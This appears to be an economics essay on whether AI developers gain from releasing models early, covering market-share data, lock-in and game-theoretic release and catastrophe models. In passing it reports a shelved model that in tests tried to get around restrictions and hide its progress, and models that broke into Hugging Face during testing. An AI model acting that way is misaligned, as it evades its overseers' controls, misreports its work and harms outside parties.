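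A firm's market share can fall without the firm losing any customers. Suppose the first firm signs up 100 customers before its rival arrives and never loses one. If the market then grows to 1,000 customers and the firms split the newcomers equally, the first firm has 550 customers and its share has dropped from 100% to 55%. Something like this may have happened to ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) gives an estimate of 810 million monthly users for late 2025, so the number of users rose even as the share fell. Lock-in can help a firm keep its existing customers, but in a market growing this fast, most of the customers worth having may be new ones.

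Gemini has grown partly through Google's control of other products. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in February 2026 that Gemini had passed 750 million monthly users, 100 million more than a quarter earlier. Sensor Tower's later figure is lower, so the two must count users differently. Huang attributes Gemini's growth to its integration into Android phones and its spread across Google's services. A latecomer whose products are already on people's phones can therefore overcome much of the disadvantage of arriving late.

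An event in March 2026 tested lock-in more directly. OpenAI had signed an agreement with the US Department of War, while Anthropic had declined to work with the Pentagon. Huang reports that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate in the week of March 9, and that many appeared to switch to Claude. Claude had already passed ChatGPT in daily downloads for five days at the start of the month. Claude's share of the American market rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May. Many people can therefore leave within days, for reasons that have little to do with how good the model is. ChatGPT soon led in downloads again, but by less than before.

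A survey of individual users also suggests that lock-in is weak, though the evidence is limited. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of AI assistants in late 2025, mostly through technology forums. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the past six months and 52.9% at least three. The researchers conclude that switching costs are negligible. This goes too far, because someone who tries Gemini but keeps ChatGPT as their main assistant hasn't switched. People on technology forums are also more likely than most to try new tools.

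In the same survey, people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. They may have got used to it, or people who change assistants may be harder to please. Habit would explain why people spend so much more time in ChatGPT than in other assistants that many of them have tried.

### What businesses do

OpenAI has lost its lead more completely in business sales. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. Over the same two years, OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27% and Google's rose from 7% to 21%. The figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so they warrant some caution. Even if they overstate Anthropic's share, OpenAI's early start did not secure the business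 market.

Yet only 11% of companies changed provider over a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Market shares could still shift because the market was growing so fast. Demirer and colleagues cite another Menlo estimate that businesses' spending on API access rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. A newcomer can then overtake the first mover by winning new projects, without taking over any old ones. OpenAI's sales would have grown despite its falling share if total spending rose by more than about 85% between 2023 and 2025.

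Developers on OpenRouter switch much faster. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025, and the ten models most used in December all came out after February. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same marketplace, found that use of a new model rises quickly and then settles within weeks. But these developers chose a service built for switching, so they probably switch more readily than the average company.

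Even on OpenRouter, some switching is between models from the same firm. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's and Google's main models lost almost no use. Demirer and colleagues infer that the firms' models suit different customers. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if customers stayed with Claude because leaving was too much work.

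The researchers also found that slightly more than half of the firms on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, used a single model in mid-2025, and most of the others relied on one for more than 90% of their usage. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so this is better evidence of loyalty to a model than of loyalty to a company.

All this switching would probably not reassure Korinek and Vipra. Many digital platforms of the early 2000s also competed fiercely and lost heavily for years, until most rivals gave up and the survivors earned monopoly profits. The same could happen in AI, because the cost of training a leading model has been rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. In 2024 the leading firms' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, so a large market share was valuable mainly because it could help a firm survive to earn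 such profits later.

Their own paper shows how hard this is to predict. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI had a clear technical lead and most of the market. Fourteen months later, they had to describe several nearly equal models. A shake-out would also favour the firms that can afford to lose money the longest. OpenAI would be among them only if its early start had brought in enough money.

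### Talent and money

Researchers like to work where they have skilled colleagues and enough computing power to train the best models. Korinek and Vipra say that firms use access to computing power to recruit people, and that newcomers often have to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. Training more such researchers takes years, so for now the follower has to do without anyone the leader hires. This raises T and lowers S.

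A leader also attracts investors, and it can try to keep them from its rivals. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion, it insisted that its investors not fund competing firms.

But researchers, unlike saved memories or tested prompts, can leave and take much of the advantage with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they disagreed with OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction. Racing can therefore lose a firm talent, which lowers T. In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay $650 million to license the technology of Inflection, a smaller AI developer, and hired its co-founders and most of its staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai.

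In those three deals, the researchers moved to large companies with plenty of money and computing power. None of the three buyers had been first to the chatbot market, so the deals are stronger evidence of an advantage for rich firms than of one for early firms. A lead in AI helps a firm hire as long as it brings in money, but a rival that catches up and has a wealthy backer can hire the same people back.

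### AI that speeds up research

A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra call this the intelligence feedback loop. Google said in 2024 that AI already generated more than a quarter of its new code. Korinek and Vipra argue that the loop may let the leading developer "separate itself further and further from the competition" and end up with a monopoly, if further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly.

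Whether the lead grows depends on how one measures it. Suppose each firm's model improves by 10% a month and Firm B is one month behind. When Firm A's model scores 10 points, Firm B's scores 9.1. Two years later they score 98.5 and 89.5. The gap has grown from 0.9 points to 9, but Firm B is still one month behind. It also stays one month behind if progress speeds up, provided that both firms go through the same stages, but a month's lead is then worth more because more happens in a month.

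The delay itself grows only if the leader's success slows the follower down, for example by drawing away its researchers and investors. Copying the leader shortens the delay.

The loop raises T and lowers S while the gap lasts. Its effect ends once the rival catches up, but a strong enough loop could prevent that. Up to 2025, followers kept up fairly well. In Korinek and Vipra's ranking of November 2024, the best model would have won only 57.7% of comparisons with the fourth-placed firm's best model. But this is weak evidence about the future, since the loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of the research.

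A firm that wants to go more slowly gives up far less by delaying a release than by stopping training, because the loop depends on having a better model, not on selling it. While the firm runs more safety tests, its own researchers can use the model, so it can keep most of the gain.

### What six months of restraint might cost

Changes in market share give a rough idea of what a firm would lose by holding back alone. ChatGPT's share of users fell by 6.4 points in the five months to May 2026, and Anthropic's share of business spending rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2025. Both changes average about 1.3 points a month. At that rate, a firm would lose about eight points of market share in six months. A firm that held back might lose more, because the firms that lost share in these markets were still releasing new models.

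The evidence suggests that first-mover advantage in the consumer market comes mainly from habit, and to a lesser extent from memory and settings. An established assistant that paused for six months would probably keep most of its regular users but lose many of the new ones. There is little evidence that the missing user data would do it lasting harm. A pause would be riskier for a firm without an established assistant, unless that firm can reach people through a product they already use, because its rival would have six more months to build a habit among users.

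The evidence suggests that businesses face switching costs on work that already runs on one provider's models, but that being first gives a firm hardly any advantage in winning new work. Anthropic's share of spending rose from 12% to 40% in two years, so a firm that falls behind can recover if its next model is good enough. This keeps S from being very low, at least while the market is still growing.

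Research speed is the hardest to judge. Money and computing power clearly help, whichever firm was first, but the evidence that AI research lets a leader pull away permanently is still limited. If the feedback loop turns out to be strong, however, it could hurt S more than losing customers would, because a firm with a much weaker model would struggle to win them back.

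## Going early to pre-empt a rival, or for fear of missing out

A firm with a finished model can release it now or hold it back for more tests. Releasing it now may win customers whom its rival can't easily take away later, but the model may turn out to be dangerous. Choi and colleagues put both considerations into one game, which can be used to work out how large a first-mover advantage has to be before two firms skip tests that both would rather run.

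### Release now or test first

The game has two periods. In period one, each firm either goes early, releasing its model at once, or waits and tests it. A model is safe or unsafe, and nobody knows which in advance. A safe model earns its firm a profit of 1 in each period that the firm has the market to itself. An unsafe model causes a disaster as soon as the firm releases it, and the firm pays a liability of L. If both firms are in the market, each has half the customers and therefore half the profit or liability.

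Once a model is on the market, everyone finds out whether it is safe. A firm whose model causes a disaster in period one withdraws it, and the harm stops. A firm that waited releases its model in period two unless its test found a problem. If its rival is already selling a safe model, the rival keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market and the firm that waited gets the rest. The share k includes the effects of lock-in and all other advantages of being first.

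Three more numbers complete the model:

- u is the chance that a model is unsafe.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two firms' risks. At 0 the risks are independent, and at 1 the models are either both safe or both unsafe.
- δ (delta) is the weight of period two relative to period one.

The chance that both models are safe is (1 − u)(1 − u + ρu).

### Two reasons to go early

The preemption incentive, T − R, is what a firm gains by going early when its rival waits. The fear-of-missing-out incentive, P − S, is what it gains by going early when its rival does too. The signs of these two differences determine whether the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or one of the other games.

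Suppose first that the test always detects an unsafe model. A firm that waits then learns as much as it would by releasing, so going early affects only its result in period one and its market share in period two. For a firm that is alone in the market, the expected result in period one is

E_s = (1 − u) − uL.

The market share matters only if both models are safe, since otherwise at most one firm is left to serve the customers. If both are safe, going early moves a firm's share up by k − ½, either from a half to k or from 1 − k to a half. On average this is worth

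E_p = δ(1 − u)(1 − u + ρu)(k − ½).

The preemption incentive is therefore E_s + E_p. The fear-of-missing-out incentive is ½E_s + E_p, because two firms that both go early split the result of period one.

If E_s is positive, both firms go early, and this also gives them the highest joint profit. It happens when u is below 1/(1 + L), which is one in six if L is 5. If E_s is negative, the two firms would earn most by both waiting, but whether they do so depends on how E_p compares with the expected loss, |E_s|:

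- If E_p is larger than |E_s|, going early is dominant, and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- If E_p is between half of |E_s| and all of it, both waiting and both going early are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
- If E_p is smaller than half of |E_s|, waiting is dominant.

When both firms in the stag hunt go early, Choi and colleagues call it a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Each firm goes early if it expects the other to, and otherwise waits.

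### A worked example

Suppose u = 0.2, L = 5, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 1. A lone early firm then expects to lose 0.2 in period one (0.8 − 1). Both models are safe with probability 0.72, and only Firm A's is safe with probability 0.08. If both firms wait, Firm A gets half the market when both models are safe and all of it when only its own is safe, so R = 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44. If both go early, each also bears half of the 0.2 loss, so P = 0.34. A firm that goes early alone gets T = 0.72k − 0.12, and its rival gets S = 0.80 − 0.72k.

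| Share an early entrant keeps (k) | T | S | Preemption incentive (T − R) | Fear-of-missing-out incentive (P − S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.13 | −0.03 | Waiting is dominant |
| 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.04 | Both wait, or both go early |
| 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Going early is dominant |

The result changes at k = 0.64 and again at k = 0.78. Between these values, a firm's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to wait. By the rule for stag hunts, a firm at k = 0.70 waits if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to wait. At k = 0.75 it has to be more than 80% sure, so a slightly larger first-mover advantage can lead even a fairly trusting firm to go early.

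The result is just as sensitive to u, the chance that a new model is unsafe. With k at 0.85 and the other numbers unchanged, going early is best for both firms together as long as u is below about 17%. From there to 21% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and from 21% to 24% they are in a stag hunt. Above 24%, waiting is dominant. No developer can measure u to within a few percentage points, so two firms could easily disagree about which game they are in.

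Danger deters the firms here because whichever one causes a disaster bears the loss itself. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), every player suffers the same loss whoever causes the disaster, so the loss does not affect the comparison between leading and following.

The fear of missing out also depends heavily on the assumption that a firm with half the customers has half the liability. This is reasonable for harm that grows with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but much less so for a model that breaks into other companies' computers, since one copy is enough to do the harm. If each firm had to pay the full 5 for its own unsafe model, P would fall from 0.34 to −0.16, and neither firm would want to go early if its rival did, at any value of k. At k = 0.85 the game would become chicken, with one firm going early and the other waiting.

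### Why similar technology makes the race worse

Being first brings a larger share of the period-two market only if there is a rival in it. If Firm B's model turns out to be unsafe, Firm A gets all the customers anyway and had no need to hurry. The more alike the two technologies are, the more likely it is that a firm with a safe model will face a rival with a safe model, and the more it gains by entering first.

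In the example, the chance that both models are safe rises from 64% with independent risks to 80% with identical ones. At k = 0.80, this turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because E_p rises from 0.19 to 0.24 while the expected loss stays at 0.20. Choi and colleagues think AI firms' risks are correlated because many systems build on the same few models and methods and may inherit the same faults.

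Going from independent to identical risks has a fairly small effect, though. It multiplies E_p by 1/(1 − u), so if the chance of danger, u, is 20%, E_p rises by 25%. By comparison, increasing k from 0.70 to 0.85 raises E_p by 75%.

### Waiting for the other firm to go first

Real tests miss some unsafe models. Let β (beta) be the chance that a test detects an unsafe model, and suppose that it never raises a false alarm. If β is 0.8, a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 5%. The firm can then learn more by watching what happens when its rival releases a model, especially if the two models are alike. If their risks are identical, the rival's release is a perfect test of the firm's own model, and the rival bears the risk of carrying it out.

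The next example uses identical risks (ρ = 1), a small first-mover advantage (k = 0.55) and a test that detects four out of five unsafe models. As before, L = 5 and δ = 1.

| Chance that the models are unsafe (u) | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.36 | One goes early, the other waits |
| 22% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.35 | Both wait |

At 20% the firms are playing a game of chicken. One firm goes first, but each would rather it were the other, because the first earns 0.24 and the one that waits earns 0.36. At 22% neither goes first, although each would earn 0.23 if both went early and earns only 0.19 when both wait. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. The firms face some liability even if they wait, because the test is imperfect, and the extra period of sales would earn them slightly more than the added liability would cost.

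It is insufficient only from the firms' point of view. Suppose customers gain as much from a safe model as the firms earn on it. If the total harm of a disaster exceeds about 11, a little more than twice what the firms pay, society does better when both wait, so the firms' reluctance to go first is welcome.

Economists had described this kind of delay long before AI firms faced it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains that people who act early give everyone else useful information, so people may wait too long. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) cites Hoppe's 2000 result that a race to adopt a new technology can turn into a waiting game as adoption becomes less likely to be profitable. Choi and colleagues find a similar pattern as the danger rises. At low levels of danger, the firms may race even when doing so is against their joint interest. At higher levels, they may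 go early less often than would maximize their joint profit, and at very high levels they wait, as they should.

Better tests can create the dilemma. Suppose the risks are identical, with u = 0.2 and k = 0.85. If the test detects 85% of unsafe models, each firm gets 0.26 if both wait and 0.30 if both go early, so going early is best for the pair as well as for each firm. If the test detects 95%, each firm gets 0.35 if both wait, which is more than if both go early. But waiting is still not an equilibrium, because a firm gets 0.48 (T) by going early while its rival waits. A firm that waits while its rival goes early gets only 0.12 (S), so both go early and end up worse off than if both had waited.

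AI firms show little sign of holding back to watch each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within hours of each other in September 2026. But these were cheaper versions of their flagships, so neither firm had much to learn from the other's release.

### Choosing a date

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) lets each of two firms choose any release date, rather than crudely dividing time into two periods. A model's quality after t units of time (the 10% discount rate suggests years) is 1 − e^(−t), so it improves quickly at first, then more slowly. A firm's profit is its model's quality times its market share, discounted to the present. The first firm to release gets 70% of the market and the other gets 30%, or they split it equally if they release together. Poor models harm society, but the firms pay nothing for this.

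| Whose choice | Release date | Quality (best possible = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| First of two rivals | 0.38 | 32% |
| A firm without rivals | 2.40 | 91% |
| Society | 2.64 | 93% |

Most of the haste comes from rivalry. A firm with no rival releases almost as late as society would like, even though it ignores the harm to society.

The rivals' date of 0.38 is the point at which a firm earns the same from leading as from following, about 0.21. A firm that leads then has 70% of the market with a poor model, while one that follows can take until 2.40 and have 30% with a good model. If the first release were due any later, leading would earn more than following, and each firm would try to release just before the other. Had both released at 2.40, each would have earned 0.36. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) traces this result to a 1985 paper by Fudenberg and Tirole, who showed that firms competing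 to be first use up the whole gain from being first.

Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, but the payoffs imply that one firm should lead and the other follow much later. If both released at 0.38, each would earn only 0.15, while either could earn 0.21 by letting the other go first and waiting until 2.40 to release.

The mistake matters because Qi predicts that releases will come in clusters, while the corrected model predicts a long gap. Qi cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models between the 12th and the 24th. Choi and colleagues' game can explain a cluster better, since a rival's early release can make a firm keener to release early itself. Clusters may also need no special explanation, because comparable models come out so often. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied four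 developers' flagship models and found that rivals released something comparable more than once every two weeks.

The two models also give different results for small advantages. With Qi's formulas, a firm that would get only 55% of the market by going first still releases at time 1.05, less than half as long as a firm without rivals would wait. In Choi and colleagues' worked example, both firms wait even when going first would bring a 60% share. The results differ because a firm in Qi's model gets the whole advantage by releasing a day earlier, whereas in Choi and colleagues' two-period game it has to give up a whole round of testing. A one-day lead surely doesn't raise a firm's share from 50% to 70%, so Qi's model probably makes the race look worse than it is.

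Firms that choose their own release dates can still show restraint. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) finds that two firms can wait and invest together, even when being first is an advantage, if this earns each of them at least as much as leading at any earlier time. Qi's numbers never meet this condition, because a firm that releases just before the agreed date gets 70% instead of half.

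### What firms can sell while they wait

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI acted like the waiting firm in the game. 梁 (2026), in *你放假，AI在进化*, reports that the company shelved its flagship GPT-6.1 Astra just before its developer conference on September 29, despite planning an October release. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said that Astra fell short on staying within its permissions and on telling users clearly what it had done. In tests, it had tried to get around restrictions and hide its progress.

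But OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly as good as Astra at coding and using a computer, at a fifth of the price. In the game, a firm that waits has nothing to sell in period one. A firm with a good substitute gives up much less by waiting, which raises both R and S and makes restraint easier.

A firm can also release a model to some people before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that gives its newest model to defenders of computer systems before attackers can use it. Defenders need the head start because they have to build and test a repair, while an attacker only has to exploit the flaw. Releasing to defenders first was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95% of the simulated cases, though the numbers used in the simulations came partly from language models' estimates. Qi expects firms to shorten such limited releases when the first-mover advantage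 is large, because every extra week costs them sales.

### Harm that doesn't stop

A firm can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded, and switching a model off doesn't recover stolen data. If an unsafe model in the worked example reduced its firm's payoff by another 5 in period two, T at k = 0.85 would fall from 0.49 to −0.51. A firm that expected to bear that loss would then have a strong reason to wait, though one that expected to be bankrupt by then might disregard it.

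The game also treats testing as harmless. OpenAI was still testing its models in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. If tests can cause a disaster, waiting is worth less than the tables show, whatever the rival does.

### A growing market with falling prices

In the tables, the market is the same size in both periods, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's revenue is growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's more than fourfold. A larger second-period market means a larger δ, which raises E_p without changing the expected loss. With δ = 3, going early becomes dominant even at k = 0.60.

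This holds only if the early entrant also has an edge with new customers. If it keeps 80% of the original customers, the market then triples, and the firms split the new customers equally, it ends up with 60% of the larger market. E_p is then 0.72 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.216, the same as it would have been without growth (0.72 × 0.3). Since being first seems to help little in winning new business customers, growth probably intensifies the race among firms that sell to businesses less than the larger δ suggests.

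It is also doubtful that k lasts long. Zhang and colleagues followed weekly sales on OpenRouter and found that a leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period. After a year, about 4% of that share is left, and newer models from rivals have taken most of the rest. OpenRouter's buyers switch unusually easily, but a firm that skips a few months of tests to sell to them still gains little unless the early release also helps it sell its next models. There is some evidence that it does, since the revenue a developer gains from a jump in capability does not measurably decline within a year.

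Price competition weakens the motive to go early, because a larger share of the market is worth less when profits are low. If competition cut the profit per customer by 30% whenever both firms were selling, waiting would be the dominant strategy in the worked example even at k = 0.85. The price of a given level of AI capability on OpenRouter has fallen by about 70% a year, according to Zhang and colleagues, mostly because new models offer more for the money. Firms' costs have also fallen, so profits may not have shrunk as fast.

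The effect is less clear when tests are imperfect. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues find that price competition can widen the range of cases in which firms race even though it is against their joint interest. Two firms that go early together compete on price in both periods, while a firm that goes early alone has no competitor in the first. Lower prices therefore do more to make a joint early release unprofitable than to discourage a firm from going early alone.

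### If early releases pay for safety

In Zhang and colleagues' release game, which counts the cost of safety work but no harm from unsafe models, competing firms release less often than would be best for society. This fits their estimate that the profit a better model takes from rivals is only about three quarters of the benefit that customers get from it without paying. So competition makes releases too early when the models are dangerous enough and firms can't find this out quickly by other means, but not in general.

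Competition may also change the danger. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given firms strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Both release models assume that how hard the firms compete affects neither the chance that an AI model is unsafe nor the quality of the tests. Rinehart may be right about the long run, but tools that a firm builds with the income from an early release can protect only its later models. The firm still has to decide now whether to release a model that it hasn't finished testing.

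## A disaster that would ruin both firms

In Choi and colleagues' release game, a firm that waits is safe from its rival's accident and may even gain the rival's customers. But if Firm B's model did so much damage that governments banned all such models, Firm A would lose its business too, however carefully it had tested its own. Whether danger makes firms careful depends on who would bear the loss, and on whether one firm's restraint makes the loss less likely.

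### Who bears the loss

A private risk falls only on the careless firm, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. A shared disaster ruins both firms. An external risk falls on people outside the industry, and neither firm takes it into account.

To illustrate how each enters the payoffs, take a prisoner's dilemma with hypothetical values of T = 8, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 1, and suppose each firm that races creates an expected loss of 3.

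| Who bears the loss | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no danger) | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Racing is dominant |
| Only the firm that races | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | Restraint is dominant |
| Both firms, and a second racer doubles the danger | 5 | 6 | −3 | −2 | Restraint is dominant |
| Both firms, and a second racer adds no danger | 5 | 6 | 0 | −2 | Stag hunt |
| Only outsiders | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Racing is dominant |

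A private loss of 3 outweighs the 2 that a firm gains by racing, so each firm holds back. The same happens with a shared disaster if each racer adds its own danger. Racing then harms the rival too, but that doesn't affect which choice is better for the firm itself. If a second racer adds no danger, however, a firm whose rival races will suffer the loss whether or not it holds back, so it races too. If only outsiders suffer, the firms' payoffs don't change, however great the harm.

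A single incident can harm the firm that caused it, its rivals and outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an outsider, and OpenAI lost development time as a result. If governments had responded by stopping frontier development everywhere, OpenAI's rivals would have been harmed too.

Modellers also differ on which careless firms are at risk. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, only the winner of the race, or tied winners, can lose everything, while a careless firm that comes second keeps what it has earned. A firm that expects to lose is therefore less deterred from carelessness, though it also has less reason to take risks.

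The table subtracts the same loss from every payoff, but a disaster that ends profits takes more from a firm with a larger payoff. Suppose that it wipes out both firms with probability q if either races, and that joint restraint is safe. T, P and S then shrink in proportion, to 8(1 − q), 3(1 − q) and 1(1 − q), while R stays at 6. Once q passes 25%, T is smaller than R and the game is a stag hunt. But P is still three times S, so racing remains the best response to a rival that races unless disaster is certain. A higher risk does reduce how sure a firm must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, from 78% at a risk of 30% to 33% at a risk of 50%.

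### When the most advanced model sets the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, the danger depends on how far the more capable firm has moved ahead of safety research, and not on the other firm's capability. There is no risk while both firms stay below a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, the hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet) can grow with the firm's distance above it.

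When the danger depends on the most advanced model, one firm's restraint adds little safety. For example, Firm A might be at 10 units of capability and Firm B at 8, with each gaining one unit a month while it races. If only Firm B stops, the danger is the same as if both had kept racing. If only Firm A stops, Firm B reaches 10 two months later, and from then on the most advanced model is two months behind where it would have been. The leader's restraint delays the danger by the length of its lead, so it would cause no delay if the firms were level.

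A pause also doesn't remove the danger that already exists, because models above the safety threshold remain risky. If both firms stop at 10 when the threshold is at 7 and rising by half a unit a month, the risk lasts another six months.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) shows how this kind of danger affects competitors, and opens with the atomic bomb. In 1942, some American physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction that would destroy all life, killing both sides no matter who built the bomb. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million, and the project continued when the calculated risk came out slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the real uncertainty was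 whether the physicists had used the right model, a doubt that also applies to every threshold in an AI race.

In Polborn's game, each player decides how loosely to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and more likely to win, but everyone suffers a catastrophe if the loosest player passes an unknown limit. A stricter player can relax its restrictions to match the loosest without adding any danger, so it does. In any equilibrium where players don't choose at random, all players are therefore equally reckless, even if some care much less about winning than others. Whether they can stop at a given level depends only on the player who values winning most, since that player is the first to gain by going further. It is always an equilibrium for all players to have no restrictions at all.

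The risk of catastrophe can be high even when the prize is small. Suppose two firms each value winning a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, and the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. Polborn's formula gives a risk of about 7% in the safest equilibrium if a technology that is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time, and 42% if it wins 95% of the time. A firm with no competitor would take no risk, because it would already have the prize.

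A disaster can ruin both firms without killing anyone. Polborn applies the same game to criminal gangs in one city. Each gang gains by being more violent than the others, but if the violence passes some unknown level, the government cracks down on all of them. AI firms are in much the same position if they fear that an accident at one firm would lead to a ban on all of them.

### Capability, safety and enmity

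Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race in which the firms may not know who is ahead. Each firm has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The firm with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on cutting safety.

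A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works and 0 after a disaster, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a firm that cares only about profit, enmity measures how much less it earns by coming second. If second place pays 40% as much as first, e is 0.6.

The calculation is simplest when two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But the team wins half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = ½, so each team chooses

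s = μ/(2e),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With more information, teams adjust their precautions to their position. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
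| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that knows its own capability is low makes up for it by cutting safety. When both capabilities are public, the stronger team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, e. Less enmity and a larger role for skill both reduce the danger. If enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know both capabilities than only their own, because a team that knows it is well ahead can take more precautions.

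When information is public and the two firms are of equal quality, the winner takes no precautions at any level of enmity above zero. Neither firm has a lead, so whatever safety level they share, either can win outright by going slightly lower. They undercut each other until safety reaches zero.

The result assumes that even the smallest lead decides the whole race. That seems too strong for AI firms today, given how often customers and market share have moved between them. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* relaxes this assumption and finds that a race is usually more dangerous the more a small lead matters. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. The warning therefore still applies to two nearly level firms, though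 in a weaker form.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth the risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a team can raise its safety level without using resources it needs for speed, though it may fall behind its rivals. But real firms have limited staff and chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, gives each firm a fixed amount of resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

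Above the critical market size, where achieving AGI has a negative expected value, the firms still race because a catastrophe would affect them "whether they're in the market or not", as Dziuda told UChicago Harris. They may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it, and why they ask for regulation. A firm trapped in a bad race gains if a rule slows everyone.

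Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe changes at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, giving firms more resources can make development safer, especially when there are few firms. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with two firms, because they might reduce their safety work as well as slow down.

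David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a stronger claim, that the size of the disaster has no effect on the race at all. Let W be the value of a safe AGI, q the chance of disaster, D each side's loss in a disaster and I the cost of deployment. If the side that comes second gets a share f of the value, the payoffs are

- for the leader: (1 − q)(1 − f)W − qD − I
- for the follower: (1 − q)fW − qD.

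Both lines contain the expected loss, qD, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves (1 − q)(1 − 2f)W − I. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose W = 5, q = 20%, I = 1 and f = 0. If a disaster costs each side 20, the leader expects −1 and the follower −4. If it costs 100, they expect −17 and −20. In both cases leading is better than following by 3, although each side would prefer that nobody deployed, which would give them 0. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". With the same q, I and f, it covers any W from 1.25 to 6.25 when a disaster costs 20, and from 1.25 to 26.25 when it costs 100. A worse disaster widens the range of cases in which firms act against their own interest.

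The algebra is right, but the conclusion needs several assumptions:

- **The rival will deploy if the firm doesn't.** Leading is worth −1 and following −4, but if the rival would also wait, the firm should compare −1 with 0.
- **Waiting doesn't make the technology safer.** More research lowers the chance of disaster in Tan's model, but Tan compares leader and follower at the same moment, so the firm that waits gains no extra time.
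- **The risk is the same whoever deploys, and so is the loss.** If a firm puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30%, letting the rival go first costs it another tenth of D. A worse disaster then makes it keener to lead. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees it in Elon Musk's decision to found xAI as a corrective to rivals' AI.
- **The winner takes nearly everything.** The loss cancels for any f, but if the follower got half the value, nobody would have a reason to pay for going first.

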